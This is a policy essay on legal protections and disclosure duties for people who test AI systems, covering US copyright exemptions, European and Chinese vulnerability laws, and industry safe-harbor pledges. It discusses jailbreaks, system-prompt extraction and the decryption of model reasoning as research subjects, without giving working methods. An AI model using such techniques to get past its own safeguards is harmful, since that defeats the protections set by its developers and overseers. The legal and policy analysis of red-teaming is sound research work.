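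According to the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2018), Congress created the security-testing exception out of concern that section 1201 "could be construed to inhibit legitimate forms of security testing". Maria Pallante, then Register of Copyrights, wrote in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015) that the exception did not seem "sufficiently robust in light of the perils of today's connected world". Researchers who found flaws in cars, medical devices and consumer products feared lawsuits under a statute that Congress had written mainly to stop piracy.

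They therefore asked for a separate exemption. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register must consult NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that surveyed security researchers in 2016.

### Why the 2015 exemption has no reporting rule

*Library of Congress DMCA exemption hearings* (Tushnet, 2015) records testimony at a May 2015 hearing from a researcher who had found serious vulnerabilities in a chip used in a very large wireless payment system and in car security. The researcher notified the manufacturer, expecting to discuss repairs, but the company spent considerable resources trying to stop publication and raised the prospect of an expensive lawsuit under section 1201. A reporting requirement would have exposed every researcher to that risk. Manufacturers,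 in turn, fear that someone will publish a flaw in a car or a pacemaker before they can repair it.

Pallante considered whether the exemption should regulate disclosure. She supported responsible disclosure in principle and noted that the security-testing exception already counted sharing results with the developer in a tester's favor. But opinion was sharply divided, and she thought it would be difficult to define a disclosure standard in a copyright rulemaking. The exemption therefore has no rule about whom researchers must tell or when. It requires them to test in a way designed to avoid harm, and to use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of the devices or their users.

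Other government agencies did get some warning. IP Intelligence Report's *The Give and Take of the 2015 Library of Congress Sec 1201* (2015) describes a 12-month delay before the exemption took effect, except for voting machines. The Environmental Protection Agency had opposed exemptions in this area, and the Department of Transportation had substantial reservations. NTIA thought such concerns had "at best a very tenuous nexus to copyright protection". Pallante agreed but still wanted the agencies to have time to prepare. NTIA accepted that a delay might be appropriate for the related exemption on vehicle repair, provided it was as short as practicable (Federal Register, 2015).

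The delay gave the agencies a year's notice of a whole field of research and slowed researchers only once, whereas a rule requiring notice of each project would have slowed every project.

Later rulemakings loosened the exemption. The 2018 rulemaking stopped limiting it to a list of permitted devices. The exemption had also required researchers to obey every other law, so a minor, inadvertent violation of an unrelated law could lead to substantial liability under section 1201. In 2021, the Register agreed with the Justice Department that this condition was too harsh, and the exemption now only warns researchers that other laws still apply.

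The Copyright Office has supported renewing the exemption in every cycle since 2015, and by 2018 CDT was describing a consensus behind it. This is some evidence, though not strong, that a research exemption can work without a duty to report. An exemption can be renewed as long as nobody meaningfully opposes it, and the renewal process doesn't track how many researchers warned manufacturers before publishing. Most of them probably did, given how many in NTIA's survey said they voluntarily took part in coordinated disclosure.

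The exemption protects much less research on closed AI models. It covers devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired, and computers whose owner or operator has authorized the research. Anyone who tests a chatbot on its developer's servers therefore needs the developer's approval, as under the 1998 exception.

### The 2024 refusal for AI research

In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, a coalition called the Hacking Policy Council, and a group of academics that included Longpre supported him and asked for the exemption to cover "trustworthiness research" more broadly, including research on discrimination, copyright infringement and other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such research. The opponents represented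 app developers, the film, music, games and news industries, and the licensors of DVD and Blu-ray copy protection.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, advised against the exemption. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she concluded that contracts and the companies' control of their platforms restricted the research, while section 1201 probably did not.

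Her reasoning depended on what researchers do. A password check is a classic access control, and a researcher who hacked through one could violate section 1201. But the supporters had described researchers who opened second accounts after a ban. Most district courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even when the user lacks permission.

The supporters' argument about rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, was no stronger. The statute protects measures that require a user to supply information or go through some process to gain access. A rate limit only requires the user to wait. Researchers can stay within it by spacing out their requests, and OpenAI's documentation explains how.

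The supporters also pointed to guardrails, meaning the filters, hidden instructions and training that keep a model from producing harmful answers. Perlmutter thought these don't control access either, since a nearly infinite variety of prompts will get an answer. A jailbreak may defeat a guardrail's purpose, but as far as the evidence showed, the system processes it like any other prompt.

Perlmutter also looked for research that section 1201 had stopped and found no specific example. Longpre and colleagues had pointed to the earlier security exemption, a hacking allegation that OpenAI made in its litigation with the New York Times, and Weiss's petition itself, but she thought none of these relevant. One study of jailbreaks had left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot out of its main experiments, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts, but the study did not cite the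 law as a reason. The artist whom Midjourney banned had opened two more accounts and finished the project, and Perlmutter saw no evidence that Midjourney had threatened a section 1201 claim over the new accounts.

The refusal was better for researchers than it sounds. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council had asked the Copyright Office to say so in writing if jailbreaking was not circumvention, and Perlmutter came close to doing that. She also worried that an exemption might do harm by implying that section 1201 prohibits whatever the exemption leaves out. Her interpretation does not bind the courts, but a developer that sued over an ordinary jailbreak would have to argue against it. The refusal did not protect researchers from breach-of-contract claims or account suspensions, but an exemption would not have either.

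NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. Developers often give a model internal instructions, called a system prompt, and train the model not to reveal them. NTIA reasoned that the system prompt could be a copyrighted work, and that a researcher who used a jailbreak to read it would circumvent an access control.

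NTIA also gave more weight to researchers' fears. It cited an open letter with more than 350 signatures that described a chilling effect from account suspensions and legal reprisals. At the hearing, a lawyer for the entertainment and news industries pointed out that the letter never mentions section 1201 or circumvention. Longpre replied that a short community letter would not list statutes. That is fair, but the letter is then evidence only that researchers fear legal trouble in general, and for most of them that trouble is most likely to be over terms of service. Perlmutter seems right that the evidence did not connect their fears to section 1201.

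NTIA's legal point may matter more now than it did in 2024. The supporters' evidence concerned prompts that get a model to say something it shouldn't. The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI involved decrypting records of a model's reasoning, and section 1201 defines circumvention to include decrypting an encrypted work. A developer would have a better argument against someone who reproduced that flaw than against someone who tested a chatbot for bias. The developer would still have to show that the reasoning is a copyrighted work, which is doubtful for text that a model wrote. System prompts are easier to protect because people usually write them.

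If a court did apply section 1201 to encrypted reasoning, a researcher would naturally turn to the encryption-research exception, which requires asking for permission first. That requirement was written to protect films and music, but it could then apply to one of the AI flaws most useful for copying a model.

NTIA proposed wording for an exemption that would have required researchers to test in good faith, in an environment designed to avoid harm, and to use the results primarily to make the AI system more trustworthy. They could not have used or kept the results in a way that facilitated copyright infringement. The wording did not require them to notify the developer, report afterwards or observe an embargo. NTIA also dropped the requirement that the researcher own the device or have the operator's authorization, because this research mostly took place without authorization.

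Perlmutter called this last change a "dramatic expansion". She would have had significant reservations about an exemption meant mainly for other people's servers, and would have wanted to consider the risk of abuse and the cost of heavy use to the companies that run AI models. As a fallback, NTIA suggested that she interpret the existing security exemption to cover some AI research. She declined, partly because that exemption requires ownership or authorization, which would have left the researchers with the same problem.

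### Should researchers have to ask first?

The two agencies' written opinions did not discuss advance notice at length, but the witnesses did at a hearing on April 17, 2024, transcribed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024). Morgan Reed, president of the app developers' association ACT, argued that a person who tests a system's defences without contacting the company first is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker". Reed said the company can't tell the difference, so it should block that person's credit card and email address. Reed also asked whether the supporters imagined that good-faith researchers would carry some kind of token that let them past normal security.

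Geiger and Longpre answered that they did not want a token. Under the exemption, companies could still block anyone they liked, but researchers would not also face a section 1201 claim. This answers Reed's objection but does not solve the problem of account suspensions.

Researchers in Longpre's lab at MIT had already tried asking a company before starting a project they were considering on its AI systems. They reviewed its terms and emailed the company, which never replied. Reed said he was disappointed to hear this. He said Geiger had good contacts at Microsoft and Google, and the researchers could have emailed Reed himself. He thought better communication within the industry could solve such problems faster than government could.

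His offer was generous, but it supports the researchers' complaint that personal connections decide who gets access. Longpre added that thousands of researchers were studying general-purpose models, while a company might have one or two people answering emails. He also said many leading researchers had applied to the companies' access programs and been turned down or heard nothing.

Geiger raised a different practical problem. A flaw may appear only when a company uses a licensed AI model in its own product, such as an online shop's chatbot. The researcher would then have to work out whether to approach the shop, the model's developer or both. Geiger argued that negotiating with each of them would also make the research less independent.

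These objections are strong against a rule that makes researchers wait for permission, but weaker against one that lets them begin once they have sent a notice, because an overworked company would not need to answer. Nobody at the hearing proposed a notice-only rule in detail. Reed treated contacting the company as a way to get its cooperation, and the supporters replied to him on the same assumption.

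Reed also wondered whether the exemption would allow, "under the auspices of research", a security testing company to probe a competitor's model, supposedly to look for bias, and use the answers to train its own model. Geiger replied that building a commercial product from the results would probably fall outside an exemption limited "solely" to good-faith research, and that the same worry could be raised about the existing security exemption.

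That reply deals with liability after the copying, but it doesn't help a developer notice the copying while it happens. No one in the transcript discusses whether advance notice would have helped with that, and copying played almost no part in Perlmutter's decision.

The next opportunity for an exemption comes in 2027. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On October 28, the Office announced that the Register intended to recommend readopting every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. The security-research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030.

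The Office grouped the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Its summary names only the eighth, on repair, so it does not show whether any of the others covers AI research. Supporters must file their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Anyone seeking an AI exemption would have to give an example of research that section 1201 itself prevented, which Perlmutter found missing in 2024.

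### Belgium and Portugal: report to the state

In Belgium, whether a researcher's hacking is a crime depends on whether they report what they find. Since February 2023, the country has protected researchers from prosecution for hacking, and its cybersecurity law of April 26, 2024 now sets the conditions. Researchers generally don't have to get permission or give notice before they start. The main exception is that testing the systems of certain sensitive bodies, such as the intelligence services, requires their prior written agreement.

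Within 24 hours of discovering a potential vulnerability, researchers must send a short notice to the organization responsible for the system and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority. They must send a full report within 72 hours of the discovery. They must act without intent to defraud or harm, and do only what is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the vulnerability. They may not publish anything about it without the Centre's consent.

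The organization that made or runs the system therefore can't veto publication by itself. This is better than requiring the vendor's consent, because the Centre has no product to defend. But the law sets no date after which the researcher may publish anyway, so a cautious official could keep a finding secret for as long as a reluctant vendor could. Unlike CERT/CC's 45 days, the Belgian deadlines put no pressure on the vendor.

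The 24-hour deadline would also be awkward for AI research. Suppose the researcher who sends ten thousand prompts over a weekend gets the first forbidden answer on Saturday morning. If a failing safeguard counts as a vulnerability, the short notice is due on Sunday morning, before the test has finished, and the full report is due on Tuesday. By then the researcher might know that the safeguard failed once, but not whether it fails often enough to matter. Someone who finds a security flaw in a web server can usually confirm it much sooner.

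It is also uncertain whether the protection would apply. European cybersecurity law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. That probably includes a jailbreak that extracts private data, but not a chatbot's tendency to give women worse advice than men. Bias researchers may have little to fear from hacking laws anyway, though those who open false accounts to finish a study might be at risk.

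Portugal adopted a similar exemption in Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025. A researcher who finds a vulnerability must immediately report it to the system's owner or manager, the National Cybersecurity Centre, and whoever is responsible for any personal data involved. The researcher must not disrupt the service or damage data, and the law excludes techniques such as phishing, malware and attacks that overload a system. Even researchers who have the owner's consent must tell the Centre what they find.

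The Portuguese law requires researchers to keep the data they obtain confidential and to delete it within ten days of the repair. Unlike the Belgian law, it does not expressly require the Centre's consent before a researcher describes the flaw in public. However, if a model's outputs count as data obtained through the vulnerability, AI researchers would have to delete evidence they may need once the developer changes the model.

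Portugal also bars researchers from seeking any economic benefit beyond their ordinary professional pay. This is the condition in either law that deals most directly with copying, because a company that tested a rival's model to train its own would be seeking such a benefit. The condition might also exclude people who look for flaws in the hope of a reward. That would be a considerable drawback, since bug bounties are one of the main ways companies invite outside testing.

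There is little published evidence on how well either law works. A count of reports to the Belgian Centre would not show the Belgian law's effect, because some researchers would have reported without the law and others may have stayed silent because of its deadlines. Portugal's exemption is too new to judge.

### China: early reports and restricted publication

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, which took effect on September 1, 2021, put the strictest reporting duty on companies. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules encourage independent researchers to report to the company and to state databases, but don't require them to.

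The restrictions on publication apply directly to researchers, who may not publish a vulnerability before the company has provided a fix or other remedy. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must discuss it with the company and report to the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which evaluate the case first. They also may not release programs designed to exploit vulnerabilities or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the company that makes the product. The last rule would prevent a Chinese researcher from warning a foreign clearing house such as CERT/CC.

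A few months later, the Log4Shell flaw showed how these duties could conflict with ordinary coordinated disclosure. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a critical vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs. Alibaba followed the usual standards of software security and reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool. In December, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

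Foreign observers worry more about what the state does with the reports. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft said that hackers based in China were using more zero-days, vulnerabilities for which no patch exists, and that this probably reflected the first full year of the new rules. The timing fits, but the hackers could also have found or bought more vulnerabilities by other means. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso gave more direct evidence by tracing how reports made to the industry ministry could reach organizations connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, which carries out hacking operations.

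This evidence shows that a duty to report early can give the recipient a flaw to use in attacks. It doesn't prove that a particular report led to a particular attack, but intelligence agencies rarely leave such proof. A two-day deadline increases the risk because few vendors can repair a serious flaw that quickly, so the ministry will usually learn of it while it can still be exploited. The Belgian Centre also receives reports before a repair exists. The danger depends on what else the recipient does and whom it shares the reports with.

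### The Justice Department's test of conduct

The US Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security research under the CFAA does not require researchers to report the flaws they find. Its definition of good-faith research closely follows the Copyright Office's exemption. The researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the results primarily to make the technology or its users safer.

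Unlike the exemption, the policy expressly includes online services and doesn't require the operator's authorization. It is therefore better suited to testing a closed chatbot, at least when the flaw concerns security.

Reporting can still matter as evidence, because a researcher who promptly told the developer about a flaw will find it easier to show good faith than one who kept it secret for months. The policy gives extortion as an example of bad faith, so a person who threatens to publish unless the developer pays can't expect protection by calling the work research. A prosecutor could also use the definition against someone who harvested a model's answers to train a competitor, since the answers were not used primarily to make the original model safer.

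This approach leaves researchers with less certainty. A researcher in Belgium can check whether a report met the deadline, while an American has to trust a prosecutor's judgement of motives. But missing a deadline through inexperience doesn't make an American researcher a criminal. The policy's effect is hard to measure because cases that prosecutors decline to bring seldom become public.

| Law or policy | Who must be told | When | Who may block publication | Known results |
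|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201, encryption research (1998) | The researcher must try to get authorization; telling the copyright owner the findings counts in the researcher's favor | Before the circumvention; no fixed date for findings | Nobody under the exception, though a court considers how the researcher published | A court rejected the defence in 2000 for people who were not doing research |
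| Section 1201, security testing (1998) | The computer's owner or operator must authorize the test | Before testing | Nobody expressly, though the owner can attach terms to its permission | The Register considered it too weak by 2015 |
| Section 1201, security-research exemption (2015) | Nobody, if the researcher lawfully acquired the device; otherwise the operator must authorize the work | Before testing, where authorization is necessary | Nobody | Renewed in every cycle since; little help for closed AI models |
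| Belgium (2023, revised 2024) | The responsible organization and the national cybersecurity centre | Short notice within 24 hours of discovery, full report within 72 | The national centre, with no time limit | Little published evidence |
| Portugal (2025) | The system's owner or manager, the national cybersecurity centre, and whoever is responsible for personal data involved | Immediately after discovery | Nobody expressly, but the data obtained must stay confidential | Too recent to judge |
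| China (2021) | Companies must tell the industry ministry; researchers are encouraged to report | Within two days, for companies | The company, by not providing a fix, unless two ministries approve earlier publication | Sanction against Alibaba Cloud; indirect evidence that reports reach intelligence agencies |
| US Justice Department policy (2022) | Nobody | No deadline | Nobody | Hard to measure, since declined cases seldom become public |

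## What do the AI proposals and pledges of 2024 to 2026 ask of researchers?

Legislators wrote these laws with films, software and computer networks in mind, but since 2024 researchers and companies have drafted terms meant for AI. The March 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues contains two template pledges that a developer could publish on its website, one not to sue researchers and one not to suspend their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in March 2025 by 34 authors from organizations including MIT, Stanford, Google and Microsoft, adds a standard form for reporting AI flaws. Co-authors Longpre and Ruth Appel set out the paper's main requests in Stanford CRFM's announcement.

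In January 2026, HackerOne turned the idea of a safe harbor for AI research into a short text, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which its customers can adopt by changing a setting. Of the proposals and pledges from 2024 to 2026, it is the closest to a working contract. All of them ask researchers to report flaws, but they differ on registration, waiting and accounts.

| Text | Register first? | Report flaws? | Wait before publishing? | Who judges good faith? | Are accounts safe? |
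|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, pledge against lawsuits | No | Yes, promptly | Usually 90 days | Not the company alone; a court if necessary | Not under this pledge |
| Longpre and colleagues, pledge against suspensions | Yes, in the suggested version | Yes, promptly | Usually 90 days | The company, with an appeal | Yes, within limits |
| Stanford CRFM's announcement | No | Yes, on a standard form, anonymously if preferred | Yes, for a period that depends on the flaw | The company needs evidence of a broken rule before it sues | No specific promise |
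| HackerOne's statement | No | Yes | No fixed period | Not stated; HackerOne's separate explanation says the company should not decide alone | No promise |

### Registration

None of these texts requires researchers to register in order to be protected from lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues borrowed this approach from a 2022 proposal to protect social media researchers according to how they behave rather than who they are. If a company sued anyway, the researcher would have to justify the work in court, and would lose the protection if they had broken the rules.

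In an appendix, Longpre and colleagues sketch how a company could carry out the pledge against account suspensions. Before testing, researchers would first register by filing a form that lists their names, institution, account key, research focus and timeline, along with any sensitive topics that break the usage policy. When the company's filters flagged an account, its staff would look for a matching form, and the company could suspend the account if there was none.

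If there was a form, the company would check whether the account belonged to a recognized research institution, whether the violations fitted the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules, for instance by publishing a flaw without reporting it first. If it still had concerns, the company could suspend the account and explain why to the researcher's supervisor or institution. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in about 30 days.

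So although the proposal is known for its focus on conduct rather than identity, its rules for accounts also depend on identity. The form is closer to notification than to approval, because researchers could start work without waiting for an answer. But someone would have to approve their institutions beforehand, and Longpre and colleagues suggest major universities and nonprofits with a record of trusted research.

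Reid Southen, the paper's own main example, would have had trouble with the affiliation check. Southen is the artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended, and is the only one of the paper's authors listed without an institution. The appendix is only a sketch, and a company could leave the check out, but it would then learn much less from the form about who was asking.

Stanford CRFM's 2025 proposal goes in the opposite direction. Under it, companies would let outsiders report flaws anonymously and stay in contact while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which does not allow this. Anonymity helps a researcher who fears retaliation, but it can't protect a suspended account, because the researcher has to identify the account to appeal. A company could offer both registration and anonymous reporting, and researchers would have to decide which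 protection they needed more.

HackerOne's statement has no registration step, but it says researchers should contact the company before doing anything they think may fall outside its definition of good faith. This hardly affects ordinary testing, but a cautious researcher whose work resembles copying could end up asking permission most of the time.

### Reporting and waiting

The template by Longpre and colleagues requires prompt reports and an embargo. It also forbids researchers from intentionally accessing data belonging to others, a restriction that could matter a great deal in AI research. If a flaw exposes such data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy.

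This rule is sensible for someone who accidentally gains access to a hospital's database. Under a strict reading of the template, though, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues would have had to stop their 2023 study of ChatGPT's memorized training data at the first phone number, and OpenAI would not have learned how much its model could leak. A version written for AI should let researchers collect enough data to measure a leak, with limits on how they store and publish it.

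Under the 2025 proposal, researchers would include more detail in the report itself. The form covers the affected system, the time of the test, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policies it violates, with tags to help the company decide what to fix first. Some fields are optional, and software fills in others. For flaws in a model's answers, Stanford CRFM also recommends including statistics on how often the bad answers appear.

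Software security already uses standard formats. *FLARE-AI* notes that CERT/CC's vulnerability notes now follow a machine-readable standard, so security tools can process them automatically. A common form for AI flaw reports could make it easier to send one report to several developers, which matters when a jailbreak works on all of their models.

The statistics would also help researchers and developers settle whether a flaw has been fixed, but collecting them takes a lot of prompts. To measure a failure rate of about 2 percent to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, a researcher needs roughly 750 tries. Doing that in forty languages takes 30,000 prompts, three times as many as the researcher in the opening example sent over a weekend. A company that wants reports of this quality has to accept traffic that its defences against copying may well flag.

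HackerOne's statement covers research "reported to us while this program is active". It sets no deadline for the report and no embargo, though a company can add both in its own program rules. Read literally, the phrase excludes researchers who haven't reported anything. That may include someone who tests a model, finds nothing wrong and publishes the result, or someone whose study is half finished when the company objects.

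HackerOne's explanation of its safe harbors is more generous. It says that protection should apply by default to good-faith, ethically disclosed research. It also warns against making protection depend on terms that researchers accept only when they submit a report, because this leaves it unclear whether their earlier testing is protected. A careful researcher would probably still send the company a short note even if the results were reassuring.

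Clear duties can also help researchers. Longpre and colleagues describe wide disagreement over whether and when to warn a company before publishing. Without guidance, some researchers share sensitive findings only with close contacts, so neither the public nor other researchers benefit. A rule to report a flaw and publish after 90 days could lead them to publish more. However, 90 days looks dated now that Project Zero and Anthropic are moving towards 30 days for software.

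### Who decides what counts as good faith?

Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of the pledge not to sue is that the company must not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. The proposals differ on who bears the burden of proof. Under Stanford CRFM's version, a company would refrain from legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement, the published rules on what testers may do. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require researchers and auditors to show that they met the conditions, and any dispute would be decided afterwards.

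The difference could decide a case, because a university team can usually produce a research plan, an ethics approval and a complete log of its prompts. A hobbyist may have only a chat history, which is hard to get to after the company closes the account. Stanford CRFM's rule is better for independent researchers, and it puts little burden on companies because they hold the records of what every account did.

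*Frontier AI Auditing* would also deny protection to conduct that independently violates other laws, and Longpre and colleagues say much the same. A similar condition was removed from the Copyright Office's exemption for security research in 2021 because it was too harsh, and drafters of AI safe harbors could leave it out too.

HackerOne says that a company should not decide unilaterally whether research was in good faith, and that it can't withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, HackerOne says they should look to best practices and standards. These are good principles, but there is little to enforce them. HackerOne does not name an arbitrator, and it says that protection never applied if there is clear evidence of bad faith. In any serious dispute, the company is likely to claim that it has such evidence.

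These principles appear in HackerOne's explanation, not in the statement that companies adopt. A researcher could cite the explanation to show what the statement means, but the company could reply that it promised only what is in the statement.

The statement defines good faith in terms close to those of the Justice Department's 2022 policy, but extends them from security flaws to any unintended outcome of an AI system. Its examples of conduct that may fall outside the definition include withholding findings until someone pays, exfiltrating sensitive data, and copying the system, through training or other means, to build a rival product.

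This deals with copying more directly than the template of Longpre and colleagues, which has no such clause. They acknowledge in an appendix that companies will worry about their intellectual property, and that letting in more researchers makes it harder to ensure everyone follows the rules. They leave the problem to future work.

HackerOne's distinction seems sensible. It separates an academic who trains a small model on a chatbot's answers, to learn whether the chatbot's flaws carry over, from a rival who trains a competing model for sale. The clause is also less restrictive than Portugal's ban on seeking economic benefit, because it allows bug bounties. But the academic and the rival might send the same prompts, so the company may be unable to tell them apart until it learns what each did with the answers.

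### What do researchers get in return?

The pledges proposed by Longpre and colleagues include two promises besides not suing researchers and not suspending their accounts unfairly. If someone else took legal action against a researcher, the company would take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith. The company would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might be against its interests. This second promise would be hard to enforce, since a company can nearly always give another reason for a limit.

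HackerOne's statement retains the promise to help if someone else sues the researcher, but the researcher has to ask. A company that adopts the statement lifts conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis". The company also promises not to report researchers for good-faith work or sue them for bypassing technological measures, which would cover a claim under section 1201.

The statement does not commit companies to keeping researchers' accounts open. A company could adopt it, display the badge on its HackerOne page and still close the account of every researcher whose prompts set off its filters. Many researchers may be more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

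The statement also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. An online shop that adopts it can't authorize tests of the AI model its chatbot runs on, so a researcher would still need a second pledge from the model's developer. Geiger raised this problem at the 2024 copyright hearing.

### Have companies made these promises?

After reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though they thought the scope was still ambiguous. They also emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions from its usage policy but got no reply.

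Longpre and colleagues drew their account of suspensions from people who had chosen to do this work, and they point out that this sample leaves out anyone deterred by legal uncertainty. It may therefore understate how many people stay away, although people who had been suspended may also have been especially willing to talk. The paper withholds most details of the suspensions to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many involved a misunderstanding. It also says that OpenAI often enforced its policy laxly. The evidence supports the claim that researchers risk suspension, but it isn't enough to estimate how often suspensions happen.

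Three months later, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, wrote that some companies supported the idea but that many legal teams were risk-averse. Multiple companies had indicated they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.

It is unclear who has adopted HackerOne's statement. HackerOne's launch announcement lists customers, including Anthropic, General Motors and the US Department of Defense, but does not say that any of them had adopted it. The reporter Derek Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, also names no adopters, and writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally controlled their own research programs more tightly. Neither company answered his request for comment. OpenAI, for example, selects the members of its red-teaming network from applicants and commissions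 their work, which can take as little as five hours a year.

Uptake of HackerOne's older safe harbor, which covers ordinary software, gives a rough idea of how many companies might have adopted the AI version. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of an automated hacking tool, found the older safe harbor in 171 of 590 programs, or 29 percent. The makers keep the underlying data private and give no figure for the AI version. The older safe harbor dates from 2022 and is now on by default for new programs, whereas companies have to choose the AI version, so the AI version probably did not spread further in its first few months.

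The same audit suggests that many programs restrict automated tools, which is a problem for anyone who tests AI systems at scale. pwnkit classified 131 of the programs as banning such tools, another 198 as discouraging them or urging caution, and only two as expressly allowing them. The classification came from a keyword search, so some of it is probably wrong. But a script that sends ten thousand prompts is an automated tool, and HackerOne does not say in its statement whether its exemption from terms of service overrides a program's ban on automation.

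Many AI companies lack even a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner lists as AI vendors. It found that 36 percent had no channel for vulnerabilities of any kind, and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned AI risks. Among developers of AI models, about half mentioned AI and only 8 percent had no channel. The same study, under the title *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, is the source of the 115 silent vendors mentioned earlier.

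Of the company policies that mentioned AI, 67 percent included some form of safe harbor, compared with 18 percent of those that didn't. Half of the policies that didn't mention AI gave researchers guidelines on disclosure, but only 31 percent specified when or how the company would respond. A researcher could therefore be required to keep quiet without knowing whether anyone had read the report.

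The most striking finding concerns which AI flaws companies want to hear about.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden or hostile instructions that hijack a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) | 1 | 6 |

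These numbers are small because few policies mention any given flaw. Piao and colleagues think companies accept extraction flaws because their own intellectual property is at risk. Google said it rejected jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and preventing them completely may be infeasible.

Google's reasons for not paying a reward are fair. A bug bounty works best when a company can confirm a bug, fix it and close the report. But companies often use the same list to decide which research to reward and which to protect, and these reasons are much weaker grounds for denying protection. A flaw that is hard to fix can still be worth knowing about, and a jailbreak that affects one session can give one person instructions for hurting many others.

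Developers fear model extraction most, yet a researcher who finds a way to do it can usually report it and may earn a reward. There is often nowhere to report that the same model's safeguards fail in Zulu. These policies would not, however, protect someone who collected millions of a model's answers to train a rival.

Companies' lists also fit poorly with the harms that reach the public. Among about 320 recorded incidents involving companies in the study, discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26 percent and misinformation for another 15 percent. The comparison suggests that companies pay too little attention to harmful content. It does not show that they worry too much about extraction, because the database relies heavily on news reports, which favor visible harms, and a company whose model was stolen might well keep it quiet.

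Policies have been changing quickly, and the study's data end in August 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a bug bounty for safety and abuse problems that are not security vulnerabilities.

### Would legislators require a safe harbor?

Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to extend a planned Defense Department bug bounty for AI models from security vulnerabilities to unsafe behaviour, and to add AI to a proposed safe harbor for research on social media. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the 2025 proposal as extending legal protection by "requiring system providers to offer safe harbors". In its announcement, Stanford CRFM says only that companies should offer them.

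Publishing a jailbreak adds some risk because it reaches people who could never have found it themselves, even if a skilled intelligence agency may not need a researcher's help. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that safety testing adds no risk, on the grounds that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. The embargo in the 2024 template would make little sense if publication added no risk. A better argument is that sensible conditions can keep this risk small.

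Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten bills in seven states as of August 24, 2026, and finds no safe harbor for researchers in any of them. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io promotes legal protection for security researchers, so it had good reason to look for a safe harbor.

The review is mainly about people who use an AI model to look for security holes in another system, such as a company's website, with the owner's permission, rather than people who test a chatbot. None of the bills creates an offence for these people. The bills require large developers to publish safety plans and guard against catastrophes, including cyberattacks that cause more than a billion dollars in damage.

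No authorized test comes close to that threshold. Disclose.io worries that developers will guard against reaching it by refusing any request that looks like hacking, because a filter can't determine whether the user has permission. It presents this as an inference and acknowledges that developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed. The inference is plausible, but the review has no before-and-after evidence that any of the laws made the filters stricter.

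Disclose.io recommends that other states adopt Connecticut's wording, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorization, or beyond it, that damages data or systems. A test that the owner has approved is therefore not an attack. This would help someone testing a client's website, but it would do much less for someone testing a closed chatbot without the developer's consent, because the developer would decide whether to authorize the test. The 1998 exception for security testing has the same problem because it also depends on authorization.

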